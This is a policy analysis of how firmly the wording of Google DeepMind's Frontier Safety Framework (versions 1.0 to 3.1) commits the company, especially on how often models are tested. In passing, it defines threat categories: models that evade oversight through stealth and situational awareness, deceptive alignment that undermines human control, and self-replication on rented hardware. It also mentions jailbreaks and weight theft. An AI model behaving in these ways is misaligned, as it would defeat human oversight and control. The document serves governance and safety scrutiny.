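# Commitment Language in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 2024 to 2026

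## What is the Frontier Safety Framework, and which versions are compared?

The Frontier Safety Framework (the Framework) is Google's published protocols for detecting and reducing severe risks from its most capable AI models. Google issued the first version in May 2024 and has revised it three times since, most recently in April 2026. The protocols cover a few such risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyber attack, or one that undermines human control. Google handles other harms through its wider responsibility practices.

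Several AI companies have similar documents, and the idea behind them is only a little older than Google's framework. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, from October 2023, describes an approach in which a company names its risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific safeguards at each one, and is prepared to pause development or release if those safeguards are not in place. The company makes these commitments early because, once it has a finished product and close rivals, it has a strong incentive to judge its own model leniently.

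According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and in the first version of the Framework, Google thanked it for its expertise. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve companies' documents, found many of the commitments too vague to tell whether the company had kept them, which is why the choice of a single verb matters.

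### How the Framework works

Suppose Google is developing a model that is getting good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Google's staff want to know whether the model could help someone carry out a serious cyber attack, and what to do if it could.

Google measures a model against a Critical Capability Level (CCL), a level of ability at which the model could pose heightened risk of severe harm if nothing were done about it. To set a CCL, Google identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow them. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the cyber CCL at the point where a model gives enough "uplift" with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", though it gives no figure for "severe". Uplift here means help beyond what an attacker would have without generative AI.

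Google's testers run early warning evaluations, which are meant to show that a model is nearing a CCL before it gets there. For the imagined model, these would be hacking tasks of some kind. The testers also seek to equip the model with suitable "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long job. People who use the finished model will probably do the same, so a model tested without scaffolding would look weaker than it is.

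A model that reaches the alert threshold may reach the CCL before the next round of testing. The alert is therefore an early warning, not a finding that the model is dangerous. How early it has to come depends on how much models improve between tests.

Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* specified the size of this margin, partly in effective compute, a single measure of training scale that combines model size, data, computing power and algorithmic progress. Google intended to use tests that a model would pass before it came within a sixfold increase in effective compute of the CCL, or within three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Google roughly estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large.

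At least one model has set off the cyber alert. In the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (a fact sheet that accompanies a release), Google stated that the model had passed its early warning alert threshold after marked gains on cyber attack tasks. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* quotes the card.

Once the imagined model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL and how great the risk is, consulting internal and external experts as needed. Google uses the findings to draw up a response plan. Under version 3.1, the plan may include resetting the alert threshold if the model turns out to be far from the CCL and the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, the plan will consist mostly of mitigations, of which Google has two kinds.

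Security mitigations protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who steals the hacking model's weights can run it on their own machines and train away its safeguards. Google's defences include limits on who can access the weights and tighter control of the software used to access them. Since version 2.0, Google has graded this protection on a scale of security levels published by the research institute RAND, and it names a level for each CCL on misuse or AI research.

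Deployment mitigations are safeguards against harmful use or behaviour of a model in service. In this example, they are meant to stop a customer from using Google's own products to ask the hacking model for an attack. Google can train the model to refuse, watch for suspicious use, act against accounts, verify who its users are, pay outsiders who report weaknesses, and patch "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model to ignore its training. These measures don't protect against a stolen copy running on someone else's machines, so neither kind of mitigation can replace the other.

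If the model has reached the cyber CCL, Google's staff also write a safety case before an external release, which is an assessable written argument that the risks tied to the model's CCLs have been reduced enough. It might draw on how reliably the model refuses dangerous requests in tests, how widely Google plans to release it, and what other companies' models already offer. The last of these matters because a model adds little risk if it gives attackers little they can't get elsewhere. The release goes ahead only if an internal body, which Google calls "the appropriate governance function", decides that the remaining risk is acceptable.

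Version 3.1 added a lower kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for significant but not severe harm. Google has set two TCLs, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and one for models that can understand their own situation and evade basic oversight well enough to threaten human control. A model at a TCL gets a risk assessment but needs no safety case. Google defines only the CCL for cyber attacks, so no TCL applies to the hacking model.

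### The four versions

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publishes the Framework and lists four versions on its website. The second is version 2.0, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025), and the third is version 3.0, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). In the table, "ML R&D" stands for machine learning research and development, and refers to the risk from models that speed up or take over AI research.

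| Version | Date | Pages | Main parts | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | 7 | Framework; Mitigations; Critical Capability Levels; Future work | 7 CCLs: autonomy (1), biosecurity (2), cybersecurity (2), ML R&D (2) |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | 9 | Framework; Misuse; Deceptive Alignment; Governance and Accountability; Future Work | 7 CCLs: CBRN (1), cyber (2), ML R&D (2), deceptive alignment (2) |
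| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | 16 | Framework; Misuse; Machine Learning R&D; Misalignment (exploratory); Updates and Disclosures | 7 CCLs: CBRN (1), cyber (1), harmful manipulation (1), ML R&D (2), misalignment (2, illustrative only) |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | 20 | Framework; Misuse; ML R&D and Misalignment; Governance and Accountability; Updates and Disclosures; Glossary | 5 CCLs: CBRN (1), cyber (1), harmful manipulation (1), ML R&D (2). 2 TCLs: CBRN (1), stealth and situational awareness (1) |

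The framework grew a little less than the page counts suggest, because versions 3.0 and 3.1 each include a cover page and a one-page table of contents, and the glossary takes up the last three pages of 3.1.

Every version has seven thresholds, but the risks they cover differ. The autonomy threshold in 1.0 described a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. In 2.0, Google dropped this threshold and moved most of the concern to a new part on deceptive alignment, its term in that version for AI systems that purposefully undermine human control. It also expanded biosecurity to include chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Version 3.0 added harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes settings. In 3.1, Google merged misalignment into the part on AI research. The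 new TCL for stealth and situational awareness has almost the same definition as the first of the two misalignment CCLs in 3.0.

Under the first two versions, two cyber CCLs would have applied to the hacking model, one for automating attacks on poorly defended organisations and one for helping people carry out sophisticated attacks on important targets. Only one cyber CCL applies to it under the last two versions.

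Some of the Framework's terms were introduced after the first version. Version 1.0 refers to "evaluation thresholds", which a model reaches when it "passes" a set of tests. Google introduced the term "alert threshold" for the same concept in version 2.0. The term "response plan" appears in all four texts.

Google did not announce version 3.1 separately. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the Google blog post that introduced version 3.0, describes the new manipulation threshold and the changes to misalignment and risk assessment. In April 2026, Google added two sentences about version 3.1 to that post, one on the new TCLs and one on the fuller account of risk management. To find the other changes, readers have to check the change log near the end of the framework or compare the texts.

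The name of the responsible party also changed, but before version 3.1. Version 1.0 describes Google DeepMind as already running certain tests, and version 2.0 gives two internal Google DeepMind councils named roles in overseeing the Framework. From version 3.0 onwards, the text refers only to "Google".

Version 3.1 is still the current text. On 23 September 2026, more than five months after version 3.1 was published, Rijo (2026) reported on its changes in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* and noted that it was still the newest edition on Google DeepMind's list. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, has separate sections for CCL and TCL assessments, a pairing that dates from 3.1. The report puts some of these assessments under "Loss of Control", a heading 3.1 lacks, but that is weak evidence of a new edition, and none had been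 found by early December 2026.

### What Google signed in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, four days after the first version appeared, the British and South Korean governments announced at an AI summit in Seoul that sixteen organisations, including Google, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Google's promise changed how people read that first version. The other signatories include Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. The list names "Google" and does not mention DeepMind.

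AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text that the UK government published, opens with a general undertaking to develop and deploy frontier AI responsibly. The signatories then agree to show how they have done so "by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks". The deadline was the next AI summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and Google published version 2.0 on 4 February. Google does not mention Seoul in any of the four versions, so the reason to treat the Framework as fulfilling a promise comes from the Seoul text's commitment to publish such a document.

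Eight numbered paragraphs set out what the companies will do. The first four correspond closely to the machinery of Google's Framework:

- Paragraph I: assess the risks of their models across the whole life cycle, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
- Paragraph II: set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close a model is to them.
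- Paragraph III: explain how they will choose and apply mitigations to keep risks within those thresholds, including security for unreleased weights.
- Paragraph IV: set out the processes they intend to follow if a model meets or exceeds a threshold.

The fourth paragraph also contains the strictest promise in the document. "In the extreme", the signatories commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigations can keep its risks below the thresholds. The British government put that promise near the top of its press release on the agreement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. In the case of the hacking model, Google would have to stop if neither security nor deployment safeguards could reduce the danger enough.

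The other four paragraphs cover conduct over time. Companies are to keep investing in their ability to carry out these commitments, and to assign internal roles and resources so that they adhere to them. They are also to tell the public how they are doing this, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. Under the last paragraph, they are to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments and academics help check their risk assessments and their adherence to their own frameworks.

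The commitments are voluntary, and any legal duties Google has come from elsewhere. Because the science is young, they allow a company to change its approach if it is open about the change and gives its reasons in public updates. So Google did not break the commitments simply by rewriting the Framework three times. The closing note on definitions in the Seoul text does set a standard for any new wording. Companies may define their thresholds by a model's capabilities, as Google does, or by estimates of risk or other factors, but "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

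## How can a commitment be told from an intention?

A reader can judge a promise by the standard the Seoul text sets for thresholds. A commitment names an act and a condition clearly enough for an outsider to tell whether the company kept it, while an intention only describes what the company had in mind.

Google does not explain which of its verbs are meant to express commitments and which intentions. Engineers who write technical standards and lawyers who write agreements between states have worked on this problem for decades.

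### Verbs in technical standards

Standards bodies give certain words fixed meanings so that manufacturers agree on which parts of a standard are optional. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines these words for RFCs, the documents that set out how the internet works. "Must" and "shall" mark an absolute requirement. "Should" and "recommended" mean that an engineer may ignore the item for good reasons, but has to understand and weigh the consequences first. "May" marks an item as optional, so one vendor can include it and another can leave it out.

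The drafting rules shared by two international standards bodies are similar (ISO/IEC, 2021). Drafters write "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations, "may" for permissions, "can" for possibilities and "must" for constraints from outside the standard, such as laws of nature. Requirements also have to be objectively verifiable, so drafters may not write "sufficiently strong" or "of adequate strength", which are matters of opinion. Google's "acceptable level" of risk would fail that test.

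ISO/IEC leaves "will" out of its lists of approved verbs and bars drafters from using unlisted verbs for any provision. The engineering association IEEE's *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can* reserves "will" for statements of fact. By that convention, even Google's firmest sentences, which use "will", would contain no requirements.

Diplomatic documents use "will" differently from engineering standards. When governments want an arrangement between them to have no legal force, they write "will" where a treaty would have "shall". The purpose of such a document is to embody a political commitment without creating legal rights or obligations, according to *Australia's practice concluding less than treaty status instruments*, guidance from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT). A voluntary company policy like Google's is closer to these arrangements than to an engineering standard,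 so its "will" can express a commitment even if no court would enforce it.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

A rule's firmness depends on more than its verbs. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a study of what makes some international agreements more law-like than others, distinguishes three properties. Obligation means the rule legally binds those under it. Precision means the rule defines unambiguously what they have to do. Delegation means third parties, such as courts, have authority to interpret the rule and settle disputes about it.

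Agreements can vary separately in how binding they are, how precise they are, and how much authority they give to third parties. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but gives almost no authority to any third party. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an accord on European security, is explicitly non-binding but moderately precise.

Abbott and colleagues also listed ways that states soften a promise. Members of the International Monetary Fund need only "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies, with due regard to their circumstances. Most arms control agreements let a country withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. That clause is "self-judging" because the country that wants to leave decides whether it has grounds to. The European Convention on Human Rights also has exceptions for emergencies,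 but a court supervises their use.

Vague wording is less of a problem when a court can interpret it. "Do not drive recklessly" is vaguer than a limit of 50 miles per hour, but it works as law because judges apply it case by case and build up precedent. Abbott and colleagues observe that where no such body exists, the people a vague norm is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves. The least precise provisions on their scale are so general that nobody can determine whether conduct complies.

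Leaving aside any legal requirements, Google's Framework is low on both obligation and delegation, because Google wrote it voluntarily and gives no outside body authority to interpret it. Readers therefore have to tell its commitments from its intentions mainly by the precision of the wording.

A rule can be precise without being strict. If drivers on a road normally do 50 mph and take "slowly" to mean 10 mph below their usual speed, a "drive slowly" sign will slow them down, but a 55 mph limit won't. Similarly, a vague promise that Google's staff take seriously might reduce risk more than an exact promise that Google would have met anyway. However, an outsider would have no way to show that Google had broken the vague promise.

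### Four questions for any sentence

Together these traditions suggest four questions to put to a sentence in a safety policy.

1. How strong is the verb? "Shall" and "should" differ in the standards world, as "undertake" and "endeavor" do in treaties.
2. What triggers the act? A date or a product release is a clear trigger. A phrase like "as needed" is hardly a trigger at all.
3. Who judges whether the trigger has occurred, and whether the act was good enough? Under a drafting principle of ISO, a standard may not reserve the assessment of conformity to its users, to their customers or to independent bodies. All three must be able to do it.
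4. Could an outsider show a breach? This depends on the wording, but also on what the company publishes.

A sentence can do well on one question and badly on the rest. Google wrote in version 3.0 that it aims to share information with government authorities if "we assess" that a model has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The trigger is fairly specific, but "aims" is a weak verb, and Google itself judges whether the trigger has been met, much as with the arms control clause. An outsider could show a lapse only by learning that Google had reached that conclusion and then hadn't tried to tell anyone.

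### Where Google's own verbs fall

"Will" is the strongest verb that Google regularly applies to its own conduct, since "shall" appears in none of the four versions. Google uses it for both promises and predictions, which are easy to confuse. In version 1.0, Google wrote that once a model reaches the evaluation thresholds, "we will formulate a response plan". This is a promise because Google controls whether it happens. In version 3.0, Google wrote that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". This is a candid prediction, which Google could not break the way it could break a promise.

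A better test of whether a statement is a commitment or an intention is whether Google could choose not to do what it describes. The word "we" is only a rough guide. In version 2.0, for example, Google promised without using "we" that corporate governance bodies will review and approve response plans.

Statements in the present tense are harder to classify. In version 3.0, Google wrote "we conduct a risk assessment" for the first external deployment of a new frontier model. The sentence could be a description of what Google's staff currently do or a promise about what they will do next time. A shop sign that reads "closes at six" is ambiguous in the same way. It describes the owner's habit, but it also gives customers a reason to arrive at half past five. If the owner starts closing at five, the sign is out of date, but people could reasonably disagree about whether she has broken her word.

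Standards drafters avoid the problem by separating description from requirement. ISO advises them to state information in the present tense and requirements with "shall". OASIS, the standards body for the OpenDocument file format, allows present-tense statements in a specification. A separate conformance clause can then use words such as "must" to make those statements binding on anyone who claims to conform.

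In one part of versions 3.0 and 3.1 of the Framework, Google similarly states that a mitigation process "will be applied" to models that reach a misuse CCL, then describes the steps in the present tense. One step is internal approval, and external deployments "take place only after" it. Because the opening "will" covers the steps that follow and "only after" allows no exceptions, this amounts to a promise, though it isn't worded as one. Google's description of its testing has no such opening sentence.

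"We conduct" is still more naturally read as a promise, though Google could dispute that reading. In both versions, Google also undertakes to assess "our adherence to the Framework" at least once a year. This implies that the Framework sets rules, because a company can hardly adhere to a description of its own habits.

Version 1.0 states that if a model reached the thresholds before suitable mitigations were ready, Google "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add other protocols. "Would" barely weakens the statement, because English normally uses it for hypothetical cases. The option to add other protocols weakens it more, because Google could do that instead of pausing.

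A company that says it "intends" or "aims" to do something has not promised a result. It can sincerely intend to act, change its mind a month later, and still have told the truth. "Aim" is a little weaker, because it allows for trying and failing. Both verbs are in the same category as the International Monetary Fund's "endeavor". To show a breach, an outsider would need evidence of what Google's staff had in mind or how hard they tried.

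Google addresses many of its recommendations, including those on security levels, to the whole AI industry, and a company can recommend a practice to an industry without promising to follow it. Under Bradner's definition, by contrast, an engineer who departs from a recommendation must at least weigh the consequences.

"May" is the weakest verb and also the most common. ISO/IEC tells drafters to use it only for permission and to write "can" for possibility, but Google uses it for both. Google writes that models "may pose" heightened risk and that it "may run" early warning evaluations more often if progress speeds up. Google doesn't need permission to test its own models, so the second phrase means only that it has the option of stricter testing.

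### How often each word appears

The table shows how many times each word appears in the four versions, with the rate per 1,000 words in brackets. The counts cover the main text, tables, footnotes and version 3.1's glossary, but not contents lists, web addresses or acknowledgements. They include every form of a word, such as "aimed" and "recommendation", but exclude the month of May. They include "appropriate" only where "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" qualifies a statement. The rates are approximate because the word totals are estimates.

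| Word | 1.0 (about 2,700 words) | 2.0 (about 3,850) | 3.0 (about 5,800) | 3.1 (about 7,700) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| will | 19 (7.0) | 16 (4.2) | 34 (5.9) | 43 (5.6) |
| of which "we will" | 9 (3.3) | 5 (1.3) | 7 (1.2) | 8 (1.0) |
| aim | 7 (2.6) | 6 (1.6) | 5 (0.9) | 6 (0.8) |
| intend | 2 (0.7) | 8 (2.1) | 6 (1.0) | 6 (0.8) |
| recommend | 0 | 13 (3.4) | 15 (2.6) | 16 (2.1) |
| should | 2 (0.7) | 5 (1.3) | 5 (0.9) | 6 (0.8) |
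| may | 16 (5.9) | 40 (10.4) | 51 (8.8) | 68 (8.8) |
| as/where appropriate | 3 (1.1) | 5 (1.3) | 5 (0.9) | 6 (0.8) |
| commit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By these rates alone, version 2.0 is the softest of the four. It uses "will" much less often and "may" much more often than the previous version, and the next two versions partly reversed both changes.

Some of this holds up, but many of the "may"s describe what models might do, which has no bearing on how firmly Google has committed itself. Version 1.0 never uses "we may" to introduce something Google has the option of doing, while version 2.0 does so four times, 3.0 six times and 3.1 nine times. So Google did start listing its options in version 2.0, and has listed them at about the same rate since.

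The use of "aim" and "intend" changed more than their totals suggest. Google writes "we aim" or "we are aiming" four times in version 1.0, twice in 2.0, and once each in 3.0 and 3.1. Those last two versions use "intend" only to explain the purpose of something or the meaning of a phrase, never to state Google's plans. The present tense partly replaced "aim" and "intend" as a way to state those plans, including in the sentences on testing.

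The share of "will"s that directly follow "we" fell from nearly half in version 1.0 to under a fifth in version 3.1. This is weak evidence that Google made fewer promises, because many of the newer "will"s are promises in the passive voice, such as the statement that a mitigation process "will be applied". Repetition also inflates the total number of "will"s in later versions. In version 3.0, Google describes its mitigation process twice in almost the same words, once for misuse and once for AI research.

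No form of the word "commit" appears in any of the four versions. Within days of version 1.0's publication in May 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, pointed out that Google used "aim" a lot and never "commit", and that its testing interval was therefore an aim and not a commitment. Version 1.0 does use "aim" at a higher rate than any later version, though it uses "will" nearly three times as often as "aim".

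Google did not replace "commit" with "recommend", though critics who contrast the two words may be right about the effect of its changes. "Recommend" first appeared in version 2.0 of the framework, whose text had never contained "commit". Google did accept the word "commit" elsewhere, when it signed the Seoul commitments. A promise also does not need the word. In version 1.0, Google made a loose promise when it wrote that "we will publish substantive revisions as appropriate".

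### Why a "will" can bind less than an "aim"

Counting uses of "will" also misses changes in the rest of the sentence. In version 3.0, Google stated that the Framework "will be updated at least once a year", and in version 3.1 it changed "updated" to "reviewed". Both sentences add one "will" to the total. But anyone can check Google's website for a published update, while a review can take place entirely inside the company.

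The contrast between "aim to" and "will" is even sharper. In version 1.0, Google wrote, "We aim to have this initial framework implemented by early 2025". In version 3.0, it wrote that "we will deem deployment mitigations adequate" if the evidence suggests they have reduced the increase in the likelihood of severe harm to an acceptable level.

The second sentence has the stronger verb, but Google decides whether the model has reached a CCL, what the evidence suggests and how much risk is acceptable. If Google releases a model, it has presumably judged the mitigations adequate. An outsider who disagrees could not show a breach without something like an internal finding that the risk was still unacceptable.

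The first sentence has a weak verb but includes a date. In the summer of 2025, anyone could have asked Google whether it had implemented the Framework, and a "no" would have meant it had missed its target. Google did not define "implemented", so it could have argued over whether partial implementation counted. It could also have replied that it had only aimed to finish by then, but it would still have had to explain the missed date. An outsider has no comparable question to ask about the "will" in version 3.0.

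## How often does Google say it will test its models?

Only the first version of the Framework contains a testing interval. In May 2024, Google aimed to test its models each time their effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning. It dropped both figures less than nine months later. Since September 2025, the main trigger for a test has been a new model's first external deployment, meaning its first release to anyone outside Google.

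| Version | Verb | Models covered | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | "aiming to evaluate" | "our models" | Every 6x in effective compute and every 3 months of fine-tuning |
| 2.0 | "intend to evaluate" | "our most powerful frontier models" | "Regularly", and when a model could show an "exceptional increase in capabilities" |
| 3.0 | "conduct" | New frontier models and their later versions | For the first external deployment, then after meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance |
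| 3.1 | "conduct" | New frontier models and their later versions | "Prior to" the first external deployment, then after such a gain only if Google believes it could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk |

### The sixfold rule

Google opened the testing clause of version 1.0 by stating that its frontier models "are tested periodically", without specifying how often. It gave the two figures in the next paragraph, but only as targets it was "aiming" to meet.

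The framework needed two figures because models improve in two ways. A bigger training run raises effective compute. Fine-tuning can make a model much better at a particular task with comparatively little computing power, so a rule based on compute alone could miss the improvement.

The testing interval was the same size as the safety buffer, the margin by which a warning has to come before a CCL. If the interval were larger than the buffer, a model could pass the CCL between tests without a warning. Suppose a model would reach the CCL at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the warning has to come by 100 units. If Google tests the model at 99 units and gets no warning, a sixfold interval puts the next test at 594 units, where the model sets off the warning just before reaching the CCL. With a twelvefold interval, the next test would come at 1,188 units, after the model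 had passed the CCL.

The rule had weaknesses besides its verb. Google calculates effective compute from scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, so an outsider would have needed Google's training records to tell each time effective compute had grown sixfold. Google also didn't explain whether three months of "fine-tuning progress" meant three calendar months or the amount of improvement that three months of work usually brings.

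Neither figure was tied to a model's release. Google could have trained a model with five times the effective compute of the last one it tested, fine-tuned it for two months and released it without testing it. The buffer was meant to make that safe, but it would work only if the early warning evaluations were as sensitive as Google hoped.

Google's sixfold gap was also wide for the time. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI companies' safety policies in detail, noted in 2024 that Anthropic's figure was fourfold and OpenAI's was twofold. He argued that a company with a larger gap relies more on the theory that abilities grow smoothly with compute.

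### What "regularly" means

In version 2.0, Google wrote that it intended to evaluate its most powerful frontier models "regularly". The change from "aim" to "intend" made little difference. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI companies revise their safety frameworks, puts both verbs on the same step of its four-step scale of commitment strength.

Removing the figures mattered much more. A company can test its models every month or every two years and still be testing them regularly. An outsider could show a breach only by finding that Google had almost stopped testing.

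Google stopped specifying the size of the buffer at the same time. It still promised to set an alert threshold that flags when a model may reach a CCL "before the evaluations are run again". But readers can't work out how early the alert has to come if they don't know when Google will run the evaluations again. In the glossary of version 3.1, Google places alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than CCLs, which is no easier to check.

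In version 2.0, Google added the option to test "more frequently" if progress speeds up. This is sensible but means little without a stated frequency to compare it with.

In version 2.0, Google added that it intended to evaluate any of its most powerful models that could show an exceptional jump in capabilities over earlier ones. Testing at fixed intervals might have caught such a jump late. Google also added that it intended, "where appropriate", to assess the likelihood of dangerous capabilities before and during training. The Seoul commitments contain a very similar phrase, but they also call for assessment before deployment, which the testing clause in version 2.0 does not mention.

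### A test for each new model

Google filled that gap in version 3.0 by stating that "we conduct a risk assessment" for a new frontier model's first external deployment. This improved the clause more than any other revision. A release has a public date, so outsiders at least know when to ask for the assessment.

The verb also became firmer, if the present tense counts as a promise. Zhu ranks "we conduct" with "must" and "will", above "intend" and "aim", reasoning that companies use the present tense in policy documents to state standing commitments. This is only one researcher's coding rule, but it matches the more natural reading of Google's sentence.

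Google wrote that it conducts a further assessment of a later version of the same model if that version has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". It decides whether a change is meaningful or material by running general capability tests, including automated benchmarks. Staff might run these after a round of training, for example.

This duty lasted only until Google retired the model or deployed a more capable one, so it could stop covering an older model that was still in use. Google also noted in brackets that the steps of a risk assessment "do not need to be repeated where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate", so Google could rely on parts of an old assessment even when a new one was due.

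### What changed in version 3.1

In version 3.1, Google replaced "for" with "prior to", which rules out counting an assessment finished after the release. An assessment "for" a release would normally come first, but a company could argue that one finished a week later was still for that release.

Google also now defines the assessment more clearly, as a "critical capability assessment" that measures how close a model is to the thresholds, based on early warning evaluations and other evidence. General benchmarks alone could not satisfy that definition.

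The rule for later versions became more demanding in some respects and less in others. A further assessment is required if two conditions hold together:

1. The new version has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance.
2. Google believes that the increase could materially undermine its justification for accepting the model's risks.

The second condition comes from version 3.0, where Google gave it as the reason for the rule, explaining that a material change in capabilities may mean that the risk has changed or that the old justification no longer holds. In version 3.1, Google made this reason a requirement. A large enough gain in performance, which previously triggered an assessment on its own, now does so only if Google believes the gain could have undermined the justification.

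If an update made a model much better at programming, version 3.0 would require a further assessment once Google accepted that the gain was material. Under version 3.1, Google could accept that the gain was material but conclude that the model was still so far from the cyber CCL that Google's earlier reasoning held. Google would then not have to do a further assessment, and an outsider who saw the improved programming scores would have no way to show that Google had believed its earlier reasoning no longer held.

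This is a smaller loss than it first appears, because Google removed the bracketed note about not repeating steps. Under version 3.0, that note would have let Google start assessing the same update and then reuse most of the old assessment. Google also removed the cut-off for models that a more capable one had overtaken. However, version 3.1 applies the rule only to the "external deployment" of later versions, a limit missing from the matching sentence in 3.0.

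Google added a screening step meant to show whether a model needs a full assessment. After a round of post-training (further training that follows the main training run), staff conduct "material capability change assessments" on various checkpoints, or saved copies of the model. In version 3.0, the end of a training run was only an example of when such checks "may be triggered". The newer wording is firmer, although Google writes in the glossary that it "typically" conducts the checks at this point.

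The screening relies on facts such as a model's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks. Google "may" also run lighter versions of its early warning evaluations. If staff chose not to run them, a model that improved at something dangerous without improving much on general benchmarks could get through the screening.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, praises the new text for making it easier to understand when and how Google reassesses new versions of its models. This praise is fair with respect to the procedure. The post also criticises the framework's continued reliance on internal judgment, of which the second condition is a good example.

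### What counts as a new model

Only a new model, as opposed to a new version of an old one, gets an assessment without further conditions. In the glossary of version 3.1, Google counts two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same "foundational training run".

Under this definition, a product with a new name and much better scores could still be an old model. If Google greatly improved last year's model through post-training alone, the result would be a later version, and both conditions would apply. Google writes in the same entry that it "will conduct additional testing on new versions as specified in Section 1.3", which contains the testing clause. The word "will" strengthens the case for reading the clause as a promise, but it doesn't remove the conditions.

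The rule also applies only to frontier models, which Google defines partly as those whose general capabilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". For less capable models, Google says it "may" run the screening step.

Google states in footnote 4 of version 3.1 that it may skip the assessment even for a new frontier model's first release, if the release is among its "low-risk external deployments", such as a release to a small number of trusted testers. The exception applies only if Google's internal governance body decides that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a CCL or TCL. For a CCL, this decision includes a safety case.

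That is reasonable, because outside testers often need a model before the company has finished its own tests. But these releases are private, so the public would rarely learn that Google had used the exception, let alone whether it had met the condition.

### A hypothetical year of testing

The practical effect of the changes is easier to see with an example. The models and dates here are hypothetical.

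Google tests a new frontier model, A, and releases it on 1 January. Staff fine-tune A throughout the year. They release one update in May, which barely changes what A can do, and another in September, which makes it clearly better at programming. Meanwhile, Google is training a more powerful model, B. Staff start using B inside the company in November, and Google releases it to the public the following February.

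Assume that the effective compute of Google's most advanced model grows steadily at a rate of tenfold a year. The time it takes to grow sixfold, in years, is then:

ln 6 / ln 10 ≈ 0.78

This is about 9.3 months, so the 6x rule in version 1.0 would call for a test around 10 October. If effective compute grew only fourfold a year, the test would come after ln 6 / ln 4, or about 1.29 years (15.5 months), in April of the next year. The three-month rule adds up to four tests a year at either rate, as long as the fine-tuning continues.

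| Version | Tests due on A after its release | Tests due on B before staff use it in November |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (aim) | Four, one every three months | One, around 10 October |
| 2.0 (intention) | Some, at no stated time | Some, at no stated time |
| 3.0 (present tense) | One, for the September update | None at a stated time |
| 3.1 (present tense) | One before the September update if Google believes the gain could undermine its earlier justification, otherwise none | None at a stated time |

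In this example, Google could meet the conditions of version 3.1 with two full assessments, one of A before January and one of B before February. Under version 1.0, it would have aimed for about five tests during the year in between. Both are minimums, and Google may well test more often. In versions 3.0 and 3.1, Google also describes assessing risk at various points in development, but doesn't say when.

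Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2024 rules would have called for more frequent tests. At tenfold growth a year, Anthropic's fourfold rule would have called for a test about every 7.2 months, and OpenAI's twofold rule for one about every 3.6 months.

The example also shows a gap in the current text. Google uses B internally for about three months before releasing it. Some dangers don't depend on release, since a thief could steal B's weights in December and Google's own researchers could already be using B to speed up their work. In version 3.1, Google restricts the riskiest internal uses of a model that has reached certain thresholds, but it sets no deadline that would require it to test B for those thresholds before such uses begin.

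In one partial exception, Google says it "will carry out periodic" assessments of a model's remaining risk, including from high-risk internal use, but only after it finds that the model has reached the TCL for stealth and situational awareness. Google doesn't define "periodic".

### Fixed rules or flexible ones?

When Google published version 2.0 in February 2025, Mowshowitz objected to the removal of the sixfold and three-month figures. He conceded that sixfold had already been ungenerous and that a fixed rule will sometimes be foolish, but he thought AI companies needed to make hard commitments on matters like this because there was so little trust at the time.

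He objects that if Google decides case by case when to test, the public has to trust its judgment each time, often without knowing there was a decision to make. With a fixed interval, people need to trust only that Google is keeping to it, and they can ask whether it has. Testing is also most likely to be inconvenient when a model is improving quickly and a rival is about to release its own.

There is still a good case for a flexible testing schedule. Compute is an imperfect guide to danger, and elapsed time is a worse one. Mowshowitz himself wrote of version 1.0 that there was no reason to expect checks based on calendar time to catch problems reliably, although he welcomed the three-month check. In the hypothetical year, two of the four quarterly tests would fall before July, by which time A had barely changed, and staff might have used the time better on B.

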